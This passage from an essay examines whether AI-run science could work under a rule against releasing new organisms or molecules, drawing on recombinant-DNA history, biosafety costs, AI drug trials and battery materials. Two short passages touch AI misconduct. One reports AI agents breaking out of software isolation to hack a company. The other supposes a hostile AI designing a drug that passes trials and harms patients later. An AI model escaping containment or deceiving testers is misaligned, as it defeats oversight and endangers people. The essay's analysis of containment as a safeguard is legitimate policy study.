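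The strictest version lasted only until December 1978, when NIH issued new guidelines that lowered the containment level for many experiments, exempted others entirely and let the NIH director waive the bans case by case. Revisions in 1980 and 1982 loosened the rules much further.

Part of the reason was evidence that researchers had gathered under containment. In 1979 Mark Israel, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues reported in *Science* on an experiment in a P4 laboratory with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. They put the virus's DNA into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the living bacteria, and the mice did not become infected. Critics disputed how far results from one virus applied to others. But the experiment is a good example of how work done under a containment rule can help people replace the rule, since it provided direct evidence about whether the containment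 was necessary.

### Insulin and frost

Human insulin was the first medicine to come out of this research. Diabetics had been injecting insulin from pigs and cattle, and several groups were racing to make the human version in bacteria. The guidelines affected which group won. Stephen Hall describes in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) how Walter Gilbert's group from Harvard needed a P4 laboratory because it was working with DNA copied from human cells. In September 1978 the group flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, where it worked for several weeks but cloned rat insulin by mistake. A rival team from Genentech and the City of Hope hospital had already made human insulin in August, using genes built from chemicals, which the guidelines treated much more leniently.

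The drug company Eli Lilly then got the permission it needed from NIH to grow the bacteria in quantities above ten litres. The bacteria stayed in steel vessels while the purified insulin went to patients. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the insulin in October 1982, about four years after the first bacterial insulin was made.

Research on a frost-preventing bacterium was much more difficult. *Pseudomonas syringae* lives on leaves, and a protein on its surface helps ice crystals form at temperatures just below freezing. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for this protein. They wanted to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on potato plants in a field, the only place where the bacteria could crowd out the ordinary kind and protect the crop from light frosts.

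In 1982 Lindow and Panopoulos asked NIH to approve the field trial, and it did so in 1983. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued. A federal judge blocked the trial in May 1984, and an appeals court upheld the block in February 1985 because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*). The company Advanced Genetic Sciences did the first spraying in April 1987, on a strawberry patch in Brentwood, California. Vandals had pulled up many of the plants the night before. The Berkeley team sprayed its potatoes a few days later. No genetically engineered ice-minus product ever went on sale.

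The two cases give limited support to the idea that containment hinders research very little when the product can leave without the organism, and a great deal when the organism is the product. NIH took only about a year to approve the frost trial. Most of the remaining delay came from the lawsuit and from a federal government that had not yet settled which agency should judge field trials. Insulin also had millions of patients waiting for it, whereas farmers had other ways to deal with frost.

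Insulin was unusually easy to release. Healthy people make the same hormone, so it was not new to the environment and would pass the no-novel-release rule even on a strict reading. A new molecule for kidney disease would fail that rule. The frost bacteria were arguably not very new either, since *Pseudomonas* without the ice protein also occurs in nature. The 1976 rule depended on how scientists had made an organism, not on whether similar ones already existed.

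The history also cannot show whether the precautions prevented anything. The epidemics that people feared in 1974 never came, but they might not have come without the guidelines either. The rules caused some delay and required a trip to Porton Down, which was a small burden if the hazards were real, but if they were imaginary, the rules achieved nothing except public trust. Biologists could relax the rules step by step because they expected any mistake to start small and give some warning. That approach would be much riskier for an AI that might produce something catastrophic on its first attempt.

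### What the walls cost

Research on dangerous pathogens gives a better idea of how much containment hinders science, because the rules stayed strict and someone counted the results. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the United States passed two laws on "select agents", pathogens and toxins listed because they might serve as weapons. According to a report from the National Academies, one of the laws, the PATRIOT Act, barred certain "restricted persons" from possessing them. The other, passed in 2002, required the government to regulate these agents and led to detailed rules on storing, guarding and transporting them.

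Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked in the published literature for signs of damage to research. They compared papers from before and after 2002 on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia but was not a select agent. They counted papers, authors, newcomers to the field and collaborations between institutions, and compared the number of papers with the amount of research money the US had awarded.

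The field grew by most of these measures. There were more papers and authors, the networks of collaborating organisations expanded, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But researchers joined and left the select agent field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. American anthrax researchers also published less with foreign colleagues on work that didn't use live, virulent bacteria.

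The largest effect was on cost. A million dollars funded 17 anthrax papers before the laws and 3 afterwards, so the cost per paper rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. For Ebola, Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* gives 14 papers per million dollars before and 6 afterwards, a rise from about $71,000 to about $167,000 per paper. Moseman's *Study: Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive* reports that the *Klebsiella* figures stayed the same.

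These numbers probably overstate the laws' effect. The government also greatly increased funding for select agents in the same period, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money often spends it less efficiently. New laboratories take years to build, and papers follow grants after a delay. The *Klebsiella* comparison shows that pathogen research in general did not become more expensive, but *Klebsiella* research had no similar increase in funding, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the extra money. Counting papers also gives a vaccine trial the same weight as a minor observation.

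The researchers were sure the rules slowed them down. Some said their work took twice as long because of paperwork, according to Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis and spoke to Grant for *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory, and they spent research money on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, had waited nine months for a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier. She said it took her about a month to get access to the most secure laboratory in 1998, but that by the time of the article newcomers needed six to nine months just to start training at the level below.

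Most of this burden came from security measures added to containment that already existed, but containment itself also slows research. Laboratories work at four biosafety levels, from level 1, for microbes not known to make healthy people ill, to level 4, for deadly ones with no approved treatment or vaccine. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012) describe work at level 4 in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. Background checks take between 3 and 24 months, and health screening takes another month or two. New staff then train beside a mentor until they can work alone. Everyone wears a bulky pressurised suit, which makes delicate work slow. The formal studies that regulators require before they approve a drug often compete with basic research for the same few rooms.

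An AI that ran robots could avoid some of these costs, because robots don't need pressurised suits, background checks or a two-year record of good behaviour. The laboratory would still have to decontaminate its waste, keep an exact inventory, make repairs and bring samples in. Suppose an AI laboratory without containment would produce ten times as many results per dollar as a human one, and containment made each result 5.7 times as expensive, as the anthrax figures suggest. The contained AI laboratory would still produce about 1.75 times as many results per dollar as an uncontained human laboratory. With the Ebola figures, it would produce more than four times as many. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but a large productivity gain could pay for a lot of containment.

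Containment would cost more if the rule covered everything new. The select agent rules apply to a list of known dangers, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that for synthetic DNA and RNA they cover only whole genomes. Most biology is done at biosafety levels 1 and 2, where containment is cheap. A conservative rule for an AI could not place unknown compounds or organisms at those levels by default, so a cautious verifier might send a lot of harmless chemistry to the most expensive labs.

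Slower research can also make people less safe. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the select agent policies might hold back work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to the pathogens they regulate. The warning also applies to an AI if containment keeps it from running the experiments that would find a vaccine.

### When the work stops

The US government has twice decided that containment alone was not enough. In October 2014, for example, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to catch, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of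 the MERS researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice so that they could test treatments on them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review. By then, the other 11 projects had waited up to three years.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which covered a much wider range of pathogens. It required the government to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was in place. *Nature* reported that July that NIH had suspended dozens of projects. The new policy was due within 120 days of the order, but the government missed that deadline in September 2025.

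Many of these experiments already took place in high containment. People objected to them partly because laboratories sometimes leak, and partly because a published method for making a virus more contagious is useful to anyone who wants to do so. Drexler's bargain fails on the second point because knowledge that leaves a laboratory can do harm however well the experiment is contained. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports a warning from the AI company Anthropic that an ability to design medicines could help someone make a bioweapon.

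The AI itself may also escape containment. Software isolation of AI agents failed in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* mentions the hack.

### Results that can leave

Some kinds of science would not be slowed by a rule that keeps all physical material inside containment. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, because anyone can check it at a desk. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* mentions that the company's AI model, Claude, had improved a longstanding lower bound concerning the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers.

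Measurements can leave containment almost as easily, because only the data go out and the sample stays behind. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 5 raw files from a contract laboratory, produced by two instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and measure its purity. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, the model interpreted one set in 23 minutes and the other in 19, and put the compound's purity at 96.4%. This is the kind of routine work that takes up much of a chemist's week.

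Mechanisms (explanations of how something works) and designs can leave containment too, although finding mechanisms usually takes experiments. In the same report, Anthropic says that 40% of the proteins its Mythos Preview model designed to attach to a protein called RBX1 did so in laboratory tests, compared with 3.7% for people who had entered an earlier competition with the same target. The comparison comes from the company, and the two sets of designs were not part of the same contest. A lab can make a protein and test whether it attaches without letting any of it out of the building, which is the useful fact for a containment rule.

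Experimental results are harder for outsiders to check than proofs. Another laboratory needs only the text to check a proof, but to check a claim about a protein, it has to make the protein. Under a containment rule, it could do this in its own sealed rooms if the first laboratory shared the recipe. If the rule also barred sharing the recipe, nobody else could test the results.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological discovery that needed no release. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a research group that the company had formed that spring, with its own laboratory near San Francisco. The group asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 copies of Claude worked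 for 21 hours. They went through more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months.

One of the agents noticed an odd arrangement in viruses that infect bacteria, where a gene for an unknown protein and a row of short, evenly spaced DNA repeats lay next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase. The repeats resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's human scientists then made the system in their laboratory and found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. The headline overstates the finding, because nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic calls it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase, and published the results before peer review.

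The laboratory's containment was modest. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, handles no pathogens that infect humans, and has human scientists do all the laboratory work. The search was done on computers and the test indoors, and the result was a description. A strict containment rule would probably have changed little except the cost of the test.

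How much the AI sped up the science is much less certain. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and sharing its work with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* (in Russian), he says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNAs that go with them more than a year before the announcement. The group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found for itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

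Anthropic denies this. It says that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that its biologists cannot see users' conversations, and that it did not train Claude on them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company credits earlier studies with identifying the enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, but says Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as features of a larger system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system.

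Nobody outside Anthropic can easily settle what Claude learned from whom, but on either Anthropic's account or Mestre's, 21 hours of computing did not save four years of biological research. Even if Anthropic is right on every point, the Copenhagen group was already close, so the announcement brought the knowledge forward only by the time that group would have taken to publish, which might have been months. If Mestre is right, Claude may have added very little to what his group already knew.

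How much of ART's value can be realized behind containment will depend on what it does. In its post, Anthropic compares ART with earlier discoveries that also began as oddities in nature. One of them, an enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring, became the basis of PCR, the method laboratories use to copy DNA. Laboratories use the enzyme in test tubes, so it has been enormously valuable without anyone releasing it into the environment. If ART becomes a similar tool, most of its benefits could come from use inside laboratories. Amodei suggested that it might also be useful in gene therapy, but a gene therapy has to leave the laboratory to treat a patient.

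## Can AI speed drug discovery if new molecules may not be released?

An AI in a sealed laboratory could do most of the work before a new medicine's first human test, starting with choosing a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. Human tests require people to take the new substance, and almost every new medicine, including gene therapies, has to enter a patient before it can help.

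### Where the years and the failures are

The usual totals for developing a drug are up to 15 years and $2.6 billion (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026), but time, money and risk vary greatly between stages. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimated all three for each of eight stages, using data from Eli Lilly and other large companies. Its figures are old, but they cover the early stages in unusual detail. For human trials, *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), published by the American trade group BIO, gives newer success rates.

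AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) describes the three phases of human trials, using figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 tests for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients.

In the table, the years, costs and first column of success rates come from Paul and colleagues, and the second column of success rates comes from BIO. Each cost is for one attempt at that stage, in 2008 dollars.

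| Stage | Years | Cost | Succeed (2010 estimate) | Succeed (2011–2020) | Fits inside containment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 | $1 million | 80% | no figure | Yes |
| Pick the most promising | 1.5 | $2.5 million | 75% | no figure | Yes |
| Improve them | 2 | $10 million | 85% | no figure | Yes |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 | $5 million | 69% | no figure | Yes, with room for animals |
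| Phase 1 | 1.5 | $15 million | 54% | 52% | Only if volunteers live in |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | $40 million | 34% | 29% | No, patients live at home |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | $150 million | 70% | 58% | No, patients live at home |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | $40 million | 91% | 91% | Yes, but approval lets the drug out |

The four stages before human trials take 5.5 years, and the four from phase 1 onwards take eight. BIO puts the average time from phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years. Human trials and review also account for about two thirds of the cost in Paul and colleagues' model, including the cost of failed projects.

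BIO's rates multiply to 7.9%, so about 13 candidates enter human trials for each one that a regulator approves. Of the 12 that fail, about six fail in phase 1, five in phase 2 and one in phase 3. AIAIAI.FYI reports the FDA's rates for the three phases as about 70%, 33% and 25 to 30%. With these rates, a larger share of the failures comes in phase 3, but the total is similar, at about 6%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues that even fewer cancer drugs, under 5%, get through all three phases, which take 10.8 years on average and cost $670.8 million, including failures and the cost of capital.

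### Two ways to gain

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a medicine takes 12 years to develop, including 5 years before human trials. If AI makes the early work ten times as fast, it takes half a year. The other 7 years remain, so the total is 7.5 years and development is 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the early work instantly, development would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

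Current gains seem to be well below tenfold. In Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value*, Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, says companies report doing in under two years what used to take five to seven. In the example, cutting 5 years to 2 would leave 9 years, a 1.3-fold speedup. Vert also worries that too many candidates will now reach human trials, when companies already have trouble finding enough patients.

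The history of rentosertib, a pill for a lung disease, shows the same limit. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to a candidate ready for formal safety tests took roughly 18 months. Insilico named the candidate in early 2021, so the project must have started around 2019. The phase 3 trial began in September 2026. In the company's announcement (Insilico Medicine, 2026), lead investigator Zuojun Xu expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The whole process would then take ten or eleven years, with the fast discovery work accounting for about a seventh of that time.

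AI could also help by choosing better candidates. As another illustration, if 8 of every 100 candidates that enter trials become medicines, doubling the success rate would give 16. This could matter more than speed, because trials would produce more medicines with the same volunteers and money.

Predicting which drugs will succeed is hard even with years of human data. Novartis's chief executive predicted sales of up to $5 billion a year for del-desiran, a drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, the drug then missed its goal in a late-stage trial in 2026, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value.

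Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that Stanford researchers looking for signs of success in old trials used AI agents to catalogue about 50,000 of them in less than a week. Some of the drugs targeted genes that are active mainly in one type of cell and behave more like an on-off switch than a dimmer. These drugs were 48% more likely than others to reach the market, and their trials reported 32% fewer adverse events. If a company could raise BIO's 7.9% success rate by 48%, it would reach about 12%. But this is a pattern in past drugs, and other differences between the drugs may explain part of it. Many diseases may also have no suitable target of this kind.

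The Stanford agents also proposed a cancer drug aimed at a protein called B7-H3, using only information from before January 2025. The researchers count this as a success because a drug company later pursued the same strategy and the FDA gave its therapy a special designation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies had already been testing similar drugs against B7-H3 in people for several years.

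Even a strict rule against releasing new molecules allows this kind of analysis, since it needs only records. It would also allow tests on human cells in a sealed room. But the best evidence that a new drug works comes from patients who take it. If none of the AI's molecules entered a person, the AI would get no data showing which of its predictions about people were wrong, so its candidates would improve more slowly.

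### AI-designed medicines in human trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The best-known attempt to measure how such drugs do in trials is a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 compounds with phase 1 results succeeded (about 87%), as did 4 of the 10 with phase 2 results (40%). The 75 included vaccines, old drugs for which AI had found new uses, and drugs for which AI had found only the target.

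These samples are very small, so the standard 95% intervals are wide, from 68% to 97% for phase 1 and from 12% to 74% for phase 2. The apparent advantage in phase 1 also depends on the comparison, because it looks large beside BIO's 52%, but the FDA's 70% falls inside the interval.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body absorbs and tolerates it, and AI seems good at designing molecules with the right properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Another explanation, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues, is that most AI companies chose familiar targets and chemistry that were unlikely to cause safety problems. Those choices would then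 explain some of the phase 1 success.

Since then, rentosertib has produced the most discussed result. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and can kill within a few years. The pill blocks a protein called TNIK, which Xu says nobody had linked to fibrosis before. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Medicine*) reported a randomised phase 2a trial, which followed a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

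*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial, which divided 71 patients in China into four roughly equal groups. Three groups took rentosertib for up to 12 weeks, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Patients could stay on their usual medicines. The main aim was to test safety, and the drug appeared tolerable, though there were rare cases of liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

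The lung results were encouraging but uncertain. Doctors measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that this volume rose by 98.4 ml on average in the group on 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). A rough calculation from these intervals gives the difference of 118.7 ml a 95% confidence interval of about −11 to 248 ml, so chance could explain it. Data on quality of life were mostly inconclusive, although patients on this dose reported less trouble with coughing.

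The phase 3 trial should settle the matter. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, the plan is for 320 patients at 47 centres in China to take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines. AIAIAI.FYI notes that the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, so the earlier end of Xu's estimate for approval looks optimistic.

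Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is much closer to approval. Takeda, which owns it, reports two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, 71% of patients taking zasocitinib in one trial and 69% in the other had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% and 13% on a placebo and 32% and 30% on apremilast, an existing pill. In June 2026, zasocitinib also did better than Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same protein, according to BioWorld's *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*. The FDA should decide on it in the first quarter of 2027.

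Whether AI deserves the credit is less clear. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, combined physics simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The drug's target was already well known. AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus's head of research, who said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound the company identified in 2020. However much the software sped up the search, if the FDA approves the drug in early 2027, approval will have come about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound.

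AIAIAI.FYI also lists an antibody for severe asthma, GB-0895, which Generate Biomedicines says it optimised with AI. Two phase 3 trials of 786 people each are under way, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

Several AI-assisted programmes have also failed. Bilodeau reports that Verge Genomics' VRG50635, a candidate for the fatal nerve disease ALS, did not get beyond an early-stage trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that its approach would not work well. BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, DSP-1181 looked safe in phase 1, but its developers dropped it. That review concludes that AI-assisted compounds have so far moved through trials at about the same rate as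 others.

The evidence that AI speeds up discovery is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it produces better drugs. Most of the disappointments came from what the drugs did, or failed to do, in patients, which a sealed laboratory would probably not have revealed.

### Is a clinical trial a release?

If traces of a drug in a volunteer's sewage count as a release, the no-novel-release rule blocks every medicine that contains a new molecule, however good the laboratory evidence is. Defenders of this strict reading can point out that the rule was attractive mainly because nobody needed a theory of how drugs affect the body to apply it, and that a gatekeeper would need such a theory to decide who may take which drugs.

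Animal tests can also miss serious dangers. In March 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure within a day, though they survived. This is a good reason to be careful with volunteers, but the drug harmed only those six men, who had agreed to take a risk, and it endangered nobody outside the hospital.

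A looser rule would treat consenting, monitored volunteers as inside the boundary, so that release begins only when people outside the trial get the drug. One argument for this is that trials use very little of the drug. The rentosertib phase 2a trial needed less than 230 grams. If half of the 320 patients in phase 3 take 60 mg a day for a year, they will use about 3.5 kg. If the drug went on sale and 100,000 people took that dose, they would use about 2.2 tonnes a year.

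The FDA already draws a similar line. It normally exempts drug trials from a full environmental assessment, as well as drugs on their way to market if the company expects a concentration below one part per billion where waste water enters rivers and lakes. A gatekeeper could use a limit like this, but a single number does not suit every molecule. *Collapse of a fish population after exposure to a synthetic estrogen* (Kidd et al., 2007) reports that a lake's minnows almost died out after researchers added the estrogen used in contraceptive pills to the Canadian lake for three summers. The concentration was 5 to 6 parts per trillion, roughly 1/200 of the FDA's limit. For a new molecule of unknown potency, it would be safer to limit the total number of grams in the trial or to collect the volunteers' waste.

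Drug trials also depend on the assumption that nobody designed the molecule to pass them and do harm later, which may not hold if an AI designed it. A hostile AI could design a pill that looks excellent for 52 weeks and damages the brain after ten years. Testing it would harm a few hundred people, which would be terrible but limited. Selling it would be much more dangerous. This is a reason to be stricter about sale than about trials, and perhaps to follow the first volunteers for longer than usual.

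Under the looser rule, the people who regulate trials would judge whether a drug was safe. The gatekeeper would check only that a regulator and an ethics committee had approved the study and that the doses matched the approval. The AI's rules would add little to the protection volunteers already have under drug law. They would also barely slow drug development, because a drug from an unconstrained AI would have to go through the same trials. If rentosertib is typical, trials use a few kilograms of each new drug, and the strict reading would block every new medicine to avoid that use.

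None of this applies to products that can spread by themselves, such as live vaccines and engineered gut bacteria. After a volunteer takes a pill and goes home, the amount of the drug in her body only falls, but a volunteer given a live virus might infect her family, who never consented, and the total amount of virus could grow.

Researchers can run some trials of such products inside containment. In 2017 Pierre Van Damme and colleagues at the University of Antwerp tested two new oral polio vaccines, which contain weakened live virus that vaccinated people shed in their stools. Thirty volunteers lived for 28 days in a purpose-built village of containers, 15 at a time, and the researchers treated the waste. Both vaccines looked safe enough to develop further. Health workers have since given more than a billion doses of one of them.

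The Antwerp trial also shows that a short period of containment can miss rare harms. In 2023 health officials reported polio cases in Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo caused by the new vaccine, whose weakened virus had regained its strength as it spread. This happens much less often than with the older vaccine, but a trial with 30 people had almost no chance of detecting it. The gatekeeper should therefore consider a self-spreading product released when the first volunteer goes home. For an ordinary pill, there is a good case for not counting it as released until it goes on sale.

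### Medicine without new molecules

If people adopted the strict reading anyway, an AI could still look for new uses for approved medicines, which are already in the environment. The best-documented case is baricitinib, an arthritis pill from Eli Lilly. In early February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI published a letter in *The Lancet* suggesting it for Covid-19. They had used the company's AI system to search for approved drugs that might keep the virus out of lung cells. Baricitinib was one such drug, and it was also known to reduce inflammation.

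Large randomised trials supported the suggestion. In an American-led trial of 1,033 hospital patients, all of whom received the antiviral remdesivir, those also given baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days, compared with eight for the others. In the British RECOVERY trial of 8,156 patients, 12% of those given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those given only the usual care. The FDA authorised baricitinib for emergency use in November 2020 and fully approved it in May 2022, 27 months after the letter.

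Research on most other diseases would be slower, because a pandemic supplies thousands of patients and great urgency. AI may not have been essential, because doctors tried two other anti-inflammatory drugs, dexamethasone and tocilizumab, without an AI suggesting them, and both also saved lives. Still, an old drug usually lets researchers skip the 5.5 years of early work and often phase 1. At BIO's rates, a candidate that starts at phase 2 has about a 15% chance of approval, roughly twice that of one that starts at phase 1. The containment rule would still stop the AI from running the trial, but hospitals could run it.

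Diagnostics are easier still, because they collect information from the patient without putting anything new into the body. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Finding more cancers does not always save more lives, since some would never have caused trouble.

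Other AI measurements are further from being useful. In September 2026 Insilico reported that rentosertib had lowered patients' apparent age on six "ageing clocks", AI models that estimate a person's age and risk of death from measurements of the body. The analysis covered 43 patients from the phase 2a trial. Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows* reports that scientists still debate how informative these clocks are, and quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol as saying that there is no definitive trial yet. If such clocks proved reliable, researchers could get early answers in trials where they now wait years for patients to become ill.

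AI could also improve the design of trials. The 2026 revision of Dalrymple's ARIA thesis includes clinical trial design among the fields where verified AI could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. One established method predicts how each patient would do without the drug and subtracts that prediction from the patient's result, which removes some of the noise. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the actual results, the trial needs about 1 − r² times as many patients. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would have needed 320 patients needs 240. This could shorten clinical trials, which faster discovery does not do, and it requires no new substance from the AI. But under the strict reading, it would help only trials of existing medicines and of molecules that human chemists had designed without the AI.

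## Can materials research and manufacturing work under the same rules?

A new material can often be useful while sealed inside a product, whereas a new medicine has to enter a patient before it can help. The lithium compounds in a phone battery, for example, never touch the phone's owner. Researchers can also test such a material without releasing it. They can build a battery in a sealed laboratory and charge it a thousand times there to learn most of what a buyer would want to know.

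Other materials have to spread into the environment to work. A pesticide has to land on the crop, the solvent in a paint evaporates as the paint dries, and some ship coatings work by slowly dissolving into the sea. These products can't be used without a release, so a no-novel-release rule blocks new ones as firmly as it blocks a new drug.

The right group for a material is not always obvious. For decades tyre makers have added a chemical called 6PPD to rubber to stop it cracking. Tyres shed dust as they wear, and 6PPD reacts with ozone in the air to form another compound. In 2020 Zhenyu Tian and colleagues reported in *Science* that rain was washing this compound off roads and into streams around Seattle, where it killed coho salmon. Because 6PPD seems to be locked inside the tyre, a gatekeeper could have classed tyres as enclosed and approved it.

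Catalysts are probably the easiest case, because a catalyst speeds up a reaction and can stay in the reactor while a familiar product leaves. An AI could design a new catalyst for making ammonia, and the ammonia would be the same as before, apart from any traces of the catalyst. Eli Lilly made insulin in a similar way, keeping the genetically altered bacteria inside steel vessels.

### A battery cathode from laboratory to landfill

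In many electric cars, the battery's positive electrode, or cathode, starts as a powder of lithium, nickel, cobalt and other metals combined with oxygen. Chemists keep adjusting the recipe, and adding a little of another metal can make a new substance under the main US chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). The maker must then notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before producing it. *How EPA Reviews Mixed Metal Oxides Used in Battery Cathode Active Materials*, a guide by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, counts about 25 such notices between December 2022 and January 2026.

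Whether a new cathode passes a no-novel-release rule depends on what counts as release.

| Stage | Release means leaving the laboratory | Release means leaving the product | Release means reaching air, water or soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test battery in the laboratory | Passes | Passes | Passes if the laboratory traps its dust and waste |
| Making the powder and the batteries | Stops | Stops, because the powder is not yet in a product | Passes only if the rule tolerates small escapes |
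| Driving the car | Stops | Passes | Passes unless the battery burns |
| Recycling | Stops | Stops, because shredding opens the battery | Passes only if the rule tolerates small escapes |
| Disposal | Stops | Stops once the casing fails | Stops unless a lined landfill does not count as soil |

If release means leaving the laboratory, the cathode can't power anything outside it, and only the recipe can be useful. If it means escaping from the product, years of use in a vehicle are no problem, but the material is still a loose powder during manufacturing and recycling. EPA's *Standardized Scientific Assessment for Mixed Metal Oxide (MMO) Cathode Active Materials (CAMs)* (2026) lists stack air, landfill and, in one case, water as release routes from factories that make the powder, and adds incinerators for recycling.

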